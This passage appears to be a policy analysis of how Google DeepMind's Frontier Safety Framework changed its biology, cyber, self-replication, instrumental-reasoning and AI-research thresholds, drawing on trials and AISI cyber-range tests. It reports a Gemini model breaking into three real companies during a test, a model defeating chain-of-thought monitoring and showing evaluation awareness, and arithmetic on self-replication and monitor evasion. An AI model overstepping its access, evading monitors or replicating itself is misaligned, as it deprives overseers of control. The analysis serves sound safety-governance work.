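An assessor needs real figures to apply these definitions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of whether AI models help novices with this kind of laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

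The participants worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Their five tasks stood in for reverse genetics, the procedure for building a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received safety training and four hours of practice with AI models, but no laboratory protocols. They had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

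The main measure was whether people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI models and 55.3% without (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference.

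Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI assistance multiplies the chance of success in a typical task by about 1.4 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). People with AI models also got further when they failed, with higher completion at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The AI models were weakest at assembling DNA, where they often gave wrong sequences and materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

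The trial fits the amateur level of version 1.0 best, because it involved non-experts, a known sequence and a comparison with other means. A factor of 1.4 is hard to describe as "significantly enabling" when 73 of the 77 people with AI models still failed the core sequence. The trial fits version 2.0 less well. Its tasks are dual-use protocols, but a low-resourced actor would not have a fully equipped laboratory, and the trial did not measure anyone's ability to cause a mass casualty event.

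Under version 3.0, an assessor would have to convert the result into expected harm. If the factor of 1.4 applied to the hypothetical pathogen attack, the chance of success would rise from 0.1% to about 0.14%, and the model would add roughly 42 expected deaths a year. The interval runs from 26 fewer expected deaths a year to 162 more. With a threshold of 50 expected deaths a year, the best estimate is below the CCL, but the upper end of the interval is far above it.

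The trial was too small to settle even the narrower question of how much AI models help novices in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%, also far more success and a much larger benefit than the trial found. These errors are a concern because Google relies partly on expert judgement to place models near or below a CCL.

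The tasks were easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants did not have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials or join the steps into one continuous project. However, people with more practice might have got better answers from the same models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a seat on the advisory board that authorised publication, but the funders had no authority over the design.

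AI models have also improved since then. According to the summary that Mowshowitz quotes, by October 2026 Google could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon without safeguards was approaching the CBRN CCL for biological information. The word "information" matters because the novices had plenty of it and still mostly failed.

An expert might not fail in the same way. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained people can spot a wrong answer and ask a better follow-up question, which novices often cannot do. If so, the same model may help a biologist with a PhD much more than it helps an undergraduate, and a weak result for novices is a poor reason to stop measuring how much models help experts.

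## Cyberattacks

Version 1.0 had two cyber levels. Cyber autonomy level 1 was for models that carry out attacks by themselves, and Cyber enablement level 1 was for models that help people carry out attacks. Google reworded both in February 2025. In September 2025 it reworded the enablement level again and dropped the autonomy level.

### Automated attacks on weakly defended organisations

Under version 1.0, a model reached Cyber autonomy level 1 if it was capable of "fully automating opportunistic cyberattacks on organizations with a limited security posture". Opportunistic attackers go after whichever victims turn out to be vulnerable. Google accepted that people with limited expertise could already carry out such attacks, but it was concerned that automation would make each attack much cheaper and let attackers operate at scale.

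In version 2.0, Google moved the point about cost into the definition. A model now qualified if someone could use it to "drastically reduce the cost" of end-to-end attacks on the same kind of organisation, for example by fully automating them. Nearly any realistic model would reach this threshold earlier than the old one. A model that handles most of an attack but sometimes needs human help would have failed the old wording and could meet the new one. The exception is a model that automates the whole attack but costs as much to run as the human attackers it replaces.

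Google gave no figure for "drastically" and no baseline for the saving. In a footnote, it gave examples of an end-to-end attack, such as deleting or stealing critical information and disabling key systems. A model that could only break in would probably not have reached this level.

Google removed the automation level in version 3.0 and did not restore it in version 3.1. A model that attacks without human help can still reach the remaining cyber level, because doing the whole job gives its user a great deal of help. The change therefore removes coverage only of automated attacks that each do modest damage. Most attacks on weakly defended organisations are likely to be of this kind, but some could do enough damage to remain covered, such as an attack on a small water company that has poor security and supplies a whole town.

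### Help with high-impact attacks

| Part | Cyber enablement level 1 (1.0) | Cyber uplift level 1 (2.0) | Cyber uplift level 1 (3.0 and 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | "Amateur" | None stated | None stated |
| Task | "Sophisticated and severe attacks" | "High impact cyber attacks" | "High impact cyber attacks" |
| Size of help | "Enabling" the attack | "Significantly assist", with costs cut by "an order of magnitude or more" | "Sufficient uplift" |
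| Baseline | None stated | "2024 AI technology and tooling" | No generative AI |
| Harm | Included in the task | Included in the task | "Additional expected harm at severe scale" |

In 2024 Google was concerned about amateurs who could not complete the difficult steps of a severe attack. By February 2025 it was also concerned about "fairly well-resourced threat actors", who could already mount such attacks and might mount more if the attacks cost less.

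It is unclear whether a model would reach the version 2.0 threshold earlier or later than the version 1.0 threshold. A model that could guide a beginner through an attack on a power grid, but only at half the cost of hiring professionals, would meet only the version 1.0 wording. A model that made skilled hackers ten times as productive but was useless to beginners would meet only the version 2.0 wording.

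A tenfold saving is hard to achieve because Google referred to "overall" reductions in cost or resources. Suppose work inside the victim's network makes up 60% of the cost of an attack, and a model does all of it for free. The attacker still pays the other 40%, so the attack is only 2.5 times cheaper. For a tenfold saving, the model would have to remove 90% of the total cost, which includes getting in and avoiding detection.

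Since version 2.0, the cyber level has not specified an actor, which makes it broader than the CBRN level, which covers only actors with low to medium resources. A model that helped only a government's hackers could reach the cyber level.

### The change of baseline

In version 2.0, Google measured the cost saving against the AI tools of 2024. In version 3.0, Google measured uplift against a world without generative AI, which was already the baseline for CBRN weapons. It extended that baseline to all misuse levels in a footnote and gave no reason for the change.

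Suppose an attack costs $1,000,000 without AI, $500,000 with 2024 tools and $80,000 with a new model. The saving is:

- **Against 2024 tools:** $500,000 ÷ $80,000 = 6.25-fold
- **Against no generative AI:** $1,000,000 ÷ $80,000 = 12.5-fold

If Google had kept the tenfold condition and changed only the baseline, this model would have reached the level instead of missing it, so the new baseline by itself triggers the level earlier. The size of the effect depends on how much the 2024 tools had already reduced the cost. Here they had halved it, so the new baseline doubles the saving. If they had not changed the cost, both baselines would give the same result.

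Under the new baseline, a model can reach the level without being better than its competitors. Google takes competing models into account later, when it decides whether its safeguards are adequate. If similar models are already public with few safeguards, it may conclude that releasing another adds little risk.

Both baselines are hard to measure. Fewer and fewer attackers work without AI, so an assessor may have to estimate what an attack would have cost without it, or run a controlled trial in which some participants are barred from using AI. For a 2024 baseline, researchers can still run the models openly released that year, but the baseline would become less relevant over time, and the choice of tools could affect the result.

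### Cheaper attacks and severe harm

Google also replaced the tenfold condition with one about harm, which can outweigh the change of baseline. Suppose, for example, that a group has $1 million a year to spend on attacks, and that each attempt has a 10% chance of success whichever tools the group uses. Suppose also that "severe" means at least $1 billion in damage, a figure Google has not adopted.

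Without AI, the group can afford one attempt a year. At $80,000 each, it can afford 12.5, or 11.5 more. If a successful data theft causes $20 million in damage, the added expected harm is 11.5 × 0.1 × $20 million, or $23 million a year. If the group attacks a power grid and each success causes $2 billion in damage, the added expected harm is $2.3 billion a year.

The table compares four invented models, each useful for only one kind of attack. The event reading requires the attack itself to be severe, while the total reading requires the added expected harm over the year to be severe.

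| Cost per attack with the model, and target | Version 2.0: tenfold saving on 2024 tools? | Version 3.0, event reading | Version 3.0, total reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000, data theft | No (6.25-fold) | No | No ($23 million) |
| $80,000, power grid | No (6.25-fold) | Yes | Yes ($2.3 billion) |
| $250,000, power grid | No (2-fold) | Yes, if the increase is above Google's unstated minimum | No ($600 million) |
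| $40,000, data theft | Yes (12.5-fold) | No | No ($48 million) |

The $80,000 power-grid model reaches the level only under version 3.0, and the $40,000 data-theft model reaches it only under version 2.0. This is true on both readings, so it is unclear whether the rewrite makes the trigger come earlier or later overall. It may well come earlier for models that help with attacks on critical infrastructure, and it probably comes later for models that help with expensive but contained attacks on single companies.

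The data thefts in this example would have counted as high-impact attacks under version 2.0 if the victims had strong security. Google's examples in that version included stealing sensitive information from well-defended organisations, with no minimum cost to the victim.

### Whether many small attacks still count

Suppose that criminals launch 10,000 attacks a year on small firms. Of these, 5% succeed, and each success costs the victim $100,000. A new model then automates the attacks, and criminals launch 210,000 a year with the same success rate. The added expected harm is:

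**200,000 extra attempts × 0.05 × $100,000 = $1 billion a year**

Under version 1.0, this model reaches the automation level because it fully automates the attacks. Under version 2.0, it reaches the reworded automation level if the saving is drastic enough. Under version 3.0, it does not qualify if harm is judged per event, because no single attack is severe.

On the total reading, a wave of small attacks could still qualify, but only if "high impact" can describe the wave as a whole. The wording allows this, and the glossary in version 3.1 does not define the term. But Google's examples in version 2.0 involved well-defended organisations and critical infrastructure, so a wave of small attacks probably does not count.

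Google did not explain in the framework why it dropped the automation level, although it had explained the removal of the autonomy domain. The reason may be the focus on the most critical threats that Flynn and colleagues mention in general terms, since a single attack on a poorly defended firm is rarely catastrophic.

Two other arguments for dropping the level are that people with little skill can already carry out such attacks and that defenders can use AI too. Google made both points in version 2.0 but kept the level, so they do not explain what changed by September 2025. The first is also weak as an argument about scale, because an easy but slow crime can become much more common once a machine does the work.

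### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has some of the best public evidence on autonomous attacks. It tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. The results described here show what leading models can do, but none involves a Gemini model, so they don't show whether Google's models have reached a Critical Capability Level.

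AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes April 2026 tests of an Anthropic model. In The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network, a complete takeover requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take people about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the simulation, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

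AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could autonomously attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had access to the network. This is close to the automation level that Google had dropped seven months earlier. The main difference is that AISI gave the model its initial access, whereas a fully automated attack would include gaining that access. The test range also had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alerts. These conditions seriously limit what the test shows about attacks on well-defended organisations, but they matter less for the old automation level, because many poorly defended firms have nobody watching for attacks either.

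The result also depended on how much computing AISI allowed. Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens, the small units of text a model processes, so a better-funded attacker may get more out of the same model. The cost condition in version 2.0 partly accounted for this, because the price of running the model counts against the saving. Under version 3.0, an assessor has to assume what attackers' budgets are when estimating expected harm.

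In May, AISI tested a later version of Mythos Preview on two ranges. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* No model had completed Cooling Tower before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI also estimated the length, in human working time, of cyber tasks that leading models complete 80% of the time. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its estimate the previous November had been every 8 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The exact rate is uncertain because only six tasks in the set take people eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

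AISI then built a harder range called Zero Energy, a simulated company with stronger security and no planted route for an attacker. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. AISI announced on 1 December 2026 that two OpenAI models had solved the range. The run counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the times and costs come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

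| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's range in just over five hours, which may be the time of its fastest run. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it.

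The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. The network was small and had no cloud services, unlike most companies' systems. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

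The test may also understate the danger. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", and larger budgets or a human guiding the model could improve the results. Haigh noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

A median cost of $168 would probably count as a drastic saving under version 2.0's automation level, at least for the part of an attack that takes place inside the network. AISI had estimated that the easier range would take a human about 20 hours, and few specialists would work that long for $168. But the figure excludes the cost of getting into the network and avoiding a security team, so it is much weaker evidence of the overall saving.

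These results are harder to use under version 3.0. A range measures what a model can do alone, a capability that Google stopped naming in September 2025. Help Net Security notes that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, which an assessor would need to know to estimate the harm from attackers who work alongside a model. Even for fully autonomous attacks, the assessor would need to estimate how many targets have active defenders and how much damage each successful attack would do.

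Google could have kept an automation level and made it harder to reach. For example, a model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" cyber threshold if it can devise and carry out new end-to-end attack strategies against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. This standard is much higher than Google's old level for poorly defended organisations, but an evaluator can test for it more directly than for expected harm.

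### Gemini's entry into three companies

In May 2026, a Gemini model broke into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. Google confirmed this on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal reported it. Sabin (2026) explains in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Irregular, the security firm running the test, had asked the model to retrieve information from a fictional company. That company had the same name as a real one, and the model had internet access that it was not supposed to have.

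By Google's account, Gemini stopped in all three cases once it identified the companies as real. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said the model had mistaken the sites for part of its test, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Google did not regard the incidents as the model acting against its training. It told the three companies but made no public announcement, because it believed its safety measures had worked, according to Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests*.

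In the incidents, a Gemini model got into some real systems without a person directing each step. This is relevant to the old automation level but does not show that the model would have reached it. Sabin describes the techniques as basic, and the published accounts omit how many other companies the model tried to enter and how well protected the three were. The model also stopped before completing an attack of the kind Google described in version 2.0, such as stealing critical information or disabling key systems.

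Gemini's decision to stop is evidence about its behaviour and training, but is little evidence of its capabilities. A CCL applies to a model before Google adds safeguards, and someone who stole the model's weights could try to remove the training that made it stop. The decision therefore supports Google's claim that its safeguards worked, but does not show that the model was below a cyber CCL.

The incidents would not have triggered the current cyber level by themselves. In version 3.1, Google defines misuse as threat actors using a model's capabilities to cause harm, and these incidents involved no threat actor. The harm also appears to have been far from severe. But under version 1.0, the obvious next question for Google would have been whether the same model could complete such attacks when told to.

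### No Tracked Capability Level for cyber

Google introduced TCLs in April 2026 but did not create one for cyberattacks. It says only that it may add TCLs for other risks as its threat modelling develops. It has not said whether it considered and rejected a cyber TCL.

The old automation level would have been a natural starting point for a cyber TCL. An attack on a poorly defended firm can cause significant but not severe harm, which is the level of harm TCLs are meant for. Google may have thought the cyber alert threshold made one unnecessary. It may also have expected most new models to reach a cyber TCL soon, so that almost every release would need an extra assessment that did little to separate dangerous models from ordinary ones.

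Reaching an alert threshold requires less of Google than reaching a TCL, because Google may update the threshold if the model is far from the CCL and the risks are acceptable. When a model reaches a misuse TCL, Google must assess the risk that remains after safeguards and find it acceptable before any external release, except for some low-risk releases. Google may apply safeguards to a model that reaches neither, but the framework does not require that assessment for smaller cyberattacks.

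A cyber TCL could cover models that can complete attacks on weakly defended organisations without human help, where this creates a material risk of significant total harm. Counting total harm would bring in the many small attacks that the current CCL probably misses. Evaluators could test for much of this capability on ranges like those AISI already uses, as long as the model had to find its own way into the network.

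## Self-replicating agents and loss of human control

Version 1.0 had a level for AI agents that could finance and run copies of themselves. In February 2025, Google removed it and added two levels for models able to undermine human control. By April 2026, only one of the two remained, as a Tracked Capability Level (TCL).

### A model that pays for its own copies

In version 1.0, Google defined Autonomy level 1 as a model's ability to acquire resources by itself and use them to "run and sustain additional copies of itself on hardware it rents". The model had to obtain money, rent servers, start copies and keep them running. A model that could only install copies on servers a person had paid for would not have qualified. On a literal reading, a model that spread through hacked computers would not have qualified either.

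The hardest part of the definition to meet is "sustain." Suppose one copy costs $2,000 a month to run and earns $2,500 from online work. Every four copies then earn enough profit to pay for a fifth, so the number of copies grows by 25% a month and doubles about every three months. If each copy earns only $1,500, the model loses money on all of them and stops when its starting funds run out. But if the monthly cost fell to $1,400, this weaker model would reach the level without any change in its abilities. In either case, growth would probably slow as the copies began to compete for the same work.

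Google was concerned that a model that earned enough to cover its own costs could carry on harmful activity on a large scale without running short of resources. It expected this to be especially hard to contain if well-equipped bad actors supported the model. Google therefore treated autonomy as a misuse risk and left AI systems that act against people of their own accord for a later version. But the definition did not mention a misuser or any harm, so a model that could run an honest web-design business and spend the profits on servers for more copies of itself would have qualified, as would one that could fund itself through fraud. This made the level broader than the danger Google had in mind, which was a reason to revise it, though not necessarily to remove it.

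### Google's reasons for removing the level

Google wrote in a footnote on the removal that the misalignment section would cover most of the advanced risk. It judged that misuse needed only security level 2, with no heightened deployment safeguards.

The levels in the misalignment section have nothing to do with money, servers or copies. A model reaches Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 if it has enough situational awareness and stealth that, without further safeguards, Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Situational awareness here means the ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting in which the model runs. Stealth means the ability to get past basic oversight. A model could have either set of abilities without the other:

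| Hypothetical model | Autonomy level 1 (1.0) | Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 (2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Earns money and runs copies of itself, but cannot get past basic oversight | Yes | No |
| Understands its setting and can get past basic oversight, but cannot earn money or rent servers | No | Yes, if Google cannot rule out a significant loss of control |
| Can do all of these things | Yes | Yes, on the same condition |

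Google's claim is still reasonable for a misaligned model that tries to escape. Without help, the model has to get out of its developer's systems before it can run copies elsewhere, and it could hardly do that without getting past some oversight. Such a model would probably also reach Instrumental Reasoning Level 1. It might well reach that level before the old one, because Level 1 applies once Google cannot rule out the danger, whereas the old level required the full ability to replicate.

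The claim fails if a person wants the model to spread. Someone who has stolen the weights, or downloaded them after an open release, can start the first copy and tell it to make more. The model in the first row of the table would be capable enough, because it wouldn't need to hide from the person running it. Google wrote the level in 2024 to address this danger, so the misalignment section covers a related risk better than the original one.

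Only the misuse half of the footnote is left to justify the removal. The reason must lie in deployment rather than in the adequacy of security level 2, because version 2.0 recommended the same security level for the CBRN level and both cyber levels, and Google kept all three. Google did not publish its threat models, but it may have reasoned that people who use a model through its own services have no access to the weights, so the model cannot copy itself to another company's servers for them. An agent could at most open more accounts, which Google could close. Safeguards on the deployed model would then add little, and the main danger would be theft of the weights.

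If theft is the danger, however, Security Level 2 looks low. In 2024, Google was worried about "well-equipped bad actors". In version 3.1, it changed its recommendation for the three misuse CCLs to Security Level 2+, which suggests that Level 2 alone did not protect well enough against such attackers. Google has not said whether it would now reach a different conclusion about self-replicating models, and it had no obvious occasion to do so because they have no level of their own.

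Removing the level also removed a reason to test models for self-replication. Under version 1.0, if a model had passed the early warning evaluations for autonomy, Google would have drawn up a response plan. If suitable safeguards were not ready, it would have paused deployment or development or taken other steps, such as designing more precise tests. Since version 2.0, Google has had no such commitment for self-replication. In every version, Google says its risk assessment will involve cross-cutting capabilities such as agency and tool use, so its staff may still notice when a model becomes able to support itself.

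None of the other levels covers self-replication. A self-replicating model reaches the cyber level only if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks, and it reaches the higher ML R&D level only if it can replace a team of researchers. An agent that can earn modest sums and rent servers may be able to do neither. It could still do significant harm if used for large-scale fraud, though the harm might not be severe. Google created TCLs for harm of that size but has not created one for self-replication.

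### How close models are to self-replication

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on the component tasks of self-replication and found that success rates rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. AISI cautioned that success in its tests does not mean a model could replicate itself under real-world conditions.

The arithmetic of a chain of tasks shows why the caution is needed. Suppose replication takes five steps, each with a 60% chance of success, and that a failure at any step ends the attempt. The chance of completing all five is:

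**0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = about 8%**

At 5% per step, the chance of success would be about one in three million. On these assumptions, the rise that AISI measured would increase it to about one in 13, so a person who launched 100 attempts would expect about eight to succeed.

If the model can try each step up to three times, its chance of passing a step rises from 60% to about 94%, and its chance of completing all five rises to about 72%. Whether the model can retry depends on its environment. A test environment may let it retry freely, but a real hosting company may close its account after one suspicious payment.

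An average can also hide a step that the model cannot do. A model that always succeeds at three of the five steps and always fails at the other two also has a 60% success rate, but it has no chance of replicating. The hardest step therefore matters more than the average for judging how close a model is to the old autonomy level.

None of this tests the "sustain" condition very well. A copy that starts successfully might stop a week later because of a software fault or an unpaid bill. A closer test of the 2024 level would be to give an agent a small budget and check some months later whether its copies were still running and covering their costs. The cyber-range results don't test this either, since breaking into a network and keeping a small business solvent are different skills.

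The public evidence is therefore consistent with models that can do many of the tasks involved in self-replication but cannot yet reliably complete the whole process. It is too weak to show whether any Gemini model would have reached Autonomy level 1. Google's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon includes a broad assessment of loss-of-control risks, and self-replication would fit within it. But Google could omit the subject from a future report without departing from its framework.

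### The instrumental reasoning levels from February 2025 to April 2026

Instrumental reasoning is reasoning about the means to an end. It is useful in ordinary work but becomes dangerous if a model concludes that undermining its overseers would serve its goal. Flynn and colleagues described the two levels as warnings for when a model "starts to think deceptively". This is slightly misleading, because the definitions concern what a model could do, so a model that never deceives anyone can still reach the levels.

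| | 2.0 (February 2025) | 3.0 (September 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Exploratory CCL | Illustrative CCL | TCL |
| Level 2 | Exploratory CCL | Illustrative CCL | Removed |
| Monitoring of the model's reasoning | "An effective mitigation" at level 1 | "One possible mitigation" | An example of a safeguard Google could add |
| Safety case | Expected | Not mentioned for these levels | Not required for the TCL |
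| Conditions for accepting the risk | Outlined through the safety case | None | Stated |

Version 2.0 was a clear improvement because it added two levels that dealt directly with a model's ability to undermine human control, where Google previously had none, and an argument for how they fitted together. A model below level 1 would be incapable of substantially undermining human control. A model that reached level 1 would need an automated monitor to check its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Google would test the monitor in a "control evaluation", which would check whether the safeguards would catch a model that was behaving maliciously. A model would reach level 2 once no monitor could pass such a test.

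This definition of level 2 was unusually practical. It also made the level depend on both the monitor's quality and the model's ability, so a better monitor would have delayed the trigger. Google offered no safeguard for level 2 and listed the subject as future work.

Version 3.0 was mostly a step backward, although Google presented it as an expansion. Flynn and colleagues announced that the framework now addressed misaligned models that might interfere with operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) also covered this change. However, Google added no level for models that resist shutdown and left the definitions of the two existing levels unchanged. It did add protocols for its ML R&D levels, through which it now handles part of the misalignment risk.

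Google weakened its commitments for the instrumental reasoning levels. It made the levels illustrative, dropped the passage on safety cases and control evaluations, and said only that it "may" apply monitoring in high-stakes internal deployments. Its stated reason was that the approach was still at an early stage. That describes the science fairly, but the science was no more advanced in February, when Google was willing to outline what a developer should prove.

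In version 2.0, Google described the risk as AI systems that purposefully undermine human control. In version 3.0, it broadened this to agents that are potentially misaligned and hard to control. The newer description could include a model that causes damage by pursuing a badly specified goal, without intending to deceive anyone. But the definitions of the levels stayed the same, so the broader description would not have made any model reach them earlier.

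**Version 3.1 improved the treatment of level 1 and weakened that of level 2.** The TCL repeats the text of level 1 with one small change. It describes situational awareness as the ability to "discover" relevant details rather than "work out" those details. "Discover" may more naturally include finding a fact in a file as well as inferring it, but the difference is too slight to noticeably change when a model reaches the level. Google now periodically assesses the remaining risk once a model reaches the level, and misalignment is back among the domains it assesses, which are both improvements.

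The lower tier fits oddly with wording that Google wrote for severe harm. Google explains that misalignment risks may begin at the TCL and reach a severe scale at the ML R&D levels. This makes sense if a model needs research ability to do severe harm by itself, but less so if the model has access to important systems, such as the security infrastructure that Google cites as an example of a high-risk internal use.

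Google also changed its standard for accepting risk. Under version 2.0, a safety case was supposed to show that the risk would be low "even if the model were trying" to undermine human control. Under version 3.1, Google can accept the risk if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have propensities that would lead to significant harm. There is a case for this, since a capable model is less dangerous if it has no tendency to misbehave. But the older standard was safer, because a safety case that met it would still hold if Google had misjudged the model's tendencies.

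### Models that monitoring cannot catch

Level 2 covered models that might significantly undermine human control even while Google monitored their outputs, including any written reasoning. The change log for version 3.1 does not list the removal of level 2.

Removing level 2 took away little immediate protection, because neither version 2.0 nor version 3.0 had a safeguard for it. Under version 3.1, Google can also take failing monitors into account, since its assessments for the TCL may consider its defences against misaligned models. And a model that reached level 2 might be good enough at research to reach an ML R&D level, where Google applies stronger measures.

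The last point is the weakest, because evading a monitor and improving AI systems are different abilities, and a model could have the first without much of the second. Such a model would have reached level 2 in 2025. Under version 3.1 it reaches only the TCL, as do models that can get past basic oversight but not a good monitor. The framework no longer includes a point where Google must say that monitoring has stopped being enough.

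This question became more pressing with Gemini 4 Argon. Mowshowitz, summarising Google's report on the model, writes that Argon's chain of thought is readable by default, but that the model can often defeat monitoring "when motivated to do so". Evading the monitor makes Argon worse at hard tasks. Google considers chain-of-thought monitoring one of its most effective techniques, and it avoids training models directly against its monitors because they might learn to make their reasoning less informative.

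The result does not show that Argon would have reached level 2. The old definition required a risk of significantly undermining human control, and the loss of performance on hard tasks could prevent a model from doing this undetected. Google also monitors what its agents do and what they write while reasoning. Still, the result directly concerns the ability that level 2 described, and it came six months after Google removed the level. Keeping level 2 would have given Google a natural place to explain how far Argon was from reaching it.

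### Whether the remaining level is too vague

The GovAI reviewer is right that the framework's Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL is vague and names no tests. Google does not explain which oversight mechanisms are "basic", how much loss of control is "significant" or how sure it must be before ruling something out. The definition is less vague about the capabilities themselves, since it names two and briefly describes each.

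Google DeepMind also has tests for those two capabilities. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, by Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, presents a set of tests for each and treats both as prerequisites for scheming, which means knowingly and covertly pursuing an objective that conflicts with the developer's intentions. Lewis Ho and Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the paper, also helped develop versions 1.0 and 2.0 of the framework. Citing these tests in the definition of the TCL would have partly answered the reviewer's objection.

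Phuong and colleagues argue that a model that fails these tests is very likely incapable of scheming successfully once deployed, and they show how to build a safety case on this basis for Gemini models that were recent at the time. A model that passes has shown only that it has the prerequisites for scheming, so it may or may not be capable of it. The tests suit a level that a model reaches when Google "cannot rule out" the danger. Google can use a model's failure on the tests to argue that it is below the level, but can no longer make that argument once the model passes.

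Whether a model is judged to have reached the TCL still depends heavily on how sure Google must be. Suppose a model fails all 30 independent attempts at a test. With 95% confidence, its true success rate is below about 10%. After 300 straight failures, the limit falls to about 1%. An assessor who can tolerate a 10% success rate would rule out the danger after 30 failures, while one who insists on 1% would not. They would disagree about whether the model had reached the TCL despite having the same results. Google could settle this by publishing the success rate it will tolerate.

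Failures are also weaker evidence if the model detects that it is being tested, because it may perform below its full ability. This problem affects all capability tests, but it is particularly awkward here because recognising a test is itself a form of situational awareness. According to Mowshowitz, Argon shows much more evaluation awareness than earlier Gemini models did, and the evidence on how much this affects its results is mixed.

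Google concluded that it could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was "approaching" the TCL. This wording leaves open whether Argon has reached the level. The TCL's definition also contains the words "cannot rule out", so Google is uncertain whether Argon is near the point at which Google would be uncertain about human control. Version 3.1 gives little guidance on a model that is only close to the level, because Google defines alert thresholds for CCLs but not for TCLs.

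## Automating AI research

Since May 2024 Google has had two levels for models that do AI research. A model reaches the acceleration level by speeding up AI progress, and the automation level by doing the researchers' work for them. No version of either definition has included a condition about harm, so the phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale" doesn't complicate these levels. The difficulty is measuring how fast research is moving and how much of that speed comes from AI.

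### The acceleration level

| Part | Machine Learning R&D level 1 (1.0) | Machine Learning R&D uplift level 1 (2.0) | ML R&D acceleration level 1 (3.0 and 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible or actual | "Could" accelerate research "if deployed widely" | "Can or has been used" | "Has been used" |
| What speeds up | AI research at a "cutting-edge lab" or in other groups | AI progress | AI progress |
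| Size of the effect | "Significantly", e.g. algorithmic progress by 3X | "Substantially", e.g. 2x | "Substantially" |
| Baseline | None stated | "2020-2024 rates" | "Historical rates" |

In version 1.0, Google specified where research had to speed up. Since version 2.0 it has said only "AI progress", which could mean progress at Google or in the whole field. If Google accounts for a fifth of the field's progress, a model that doubles Google's pace speeds up the field by only 20%. Google would have to work six times as fast to double the field's pace. Google probably means its own progress, because it plans to use that as evidence.

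### Three times faster algorithms or twice as much progress

Google DeepMind's 3x figure applied to algorithmic progress, meaning methods that get the same result with less computing power. Its 2x figure applied to AI progress as a whole, which also depends on how much computing power developers use.

Effective compute, the measure in version 1.0 that combines these sources of progress, offers a way to convert one figure into the other. Suppose the computing power used to train leading models grows fivefold in a year while algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective compute then grows 5 × 3 = 15-fold. Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add:

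**Yearly progress = ln(growth in computing power) + ln(growth in algorithmic efficiency)**

If AI triples the pace of algorithmic progress, three years of efficiency gains take one year, so the second term triples. The table shows the result for two illustrative rates of algorithmic progress, assuming computing power grows fivefold a year.

| | Efficiency grows 3x a year | Efficiency grows 6x a year |
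|---|---|---|
| Normal yearly progress | 1.61 + 1.10 = 2.71 | 1.61 + 1.79 = 3.40 |
| Progress with algorithmic pace tripled | 4.91 | 6.98 |
| Speed-up in total progress | 1.81 times | 2.05 times |
| Algorithmic speed-up needed to double total progress | 3.5 times | 2.9 times |

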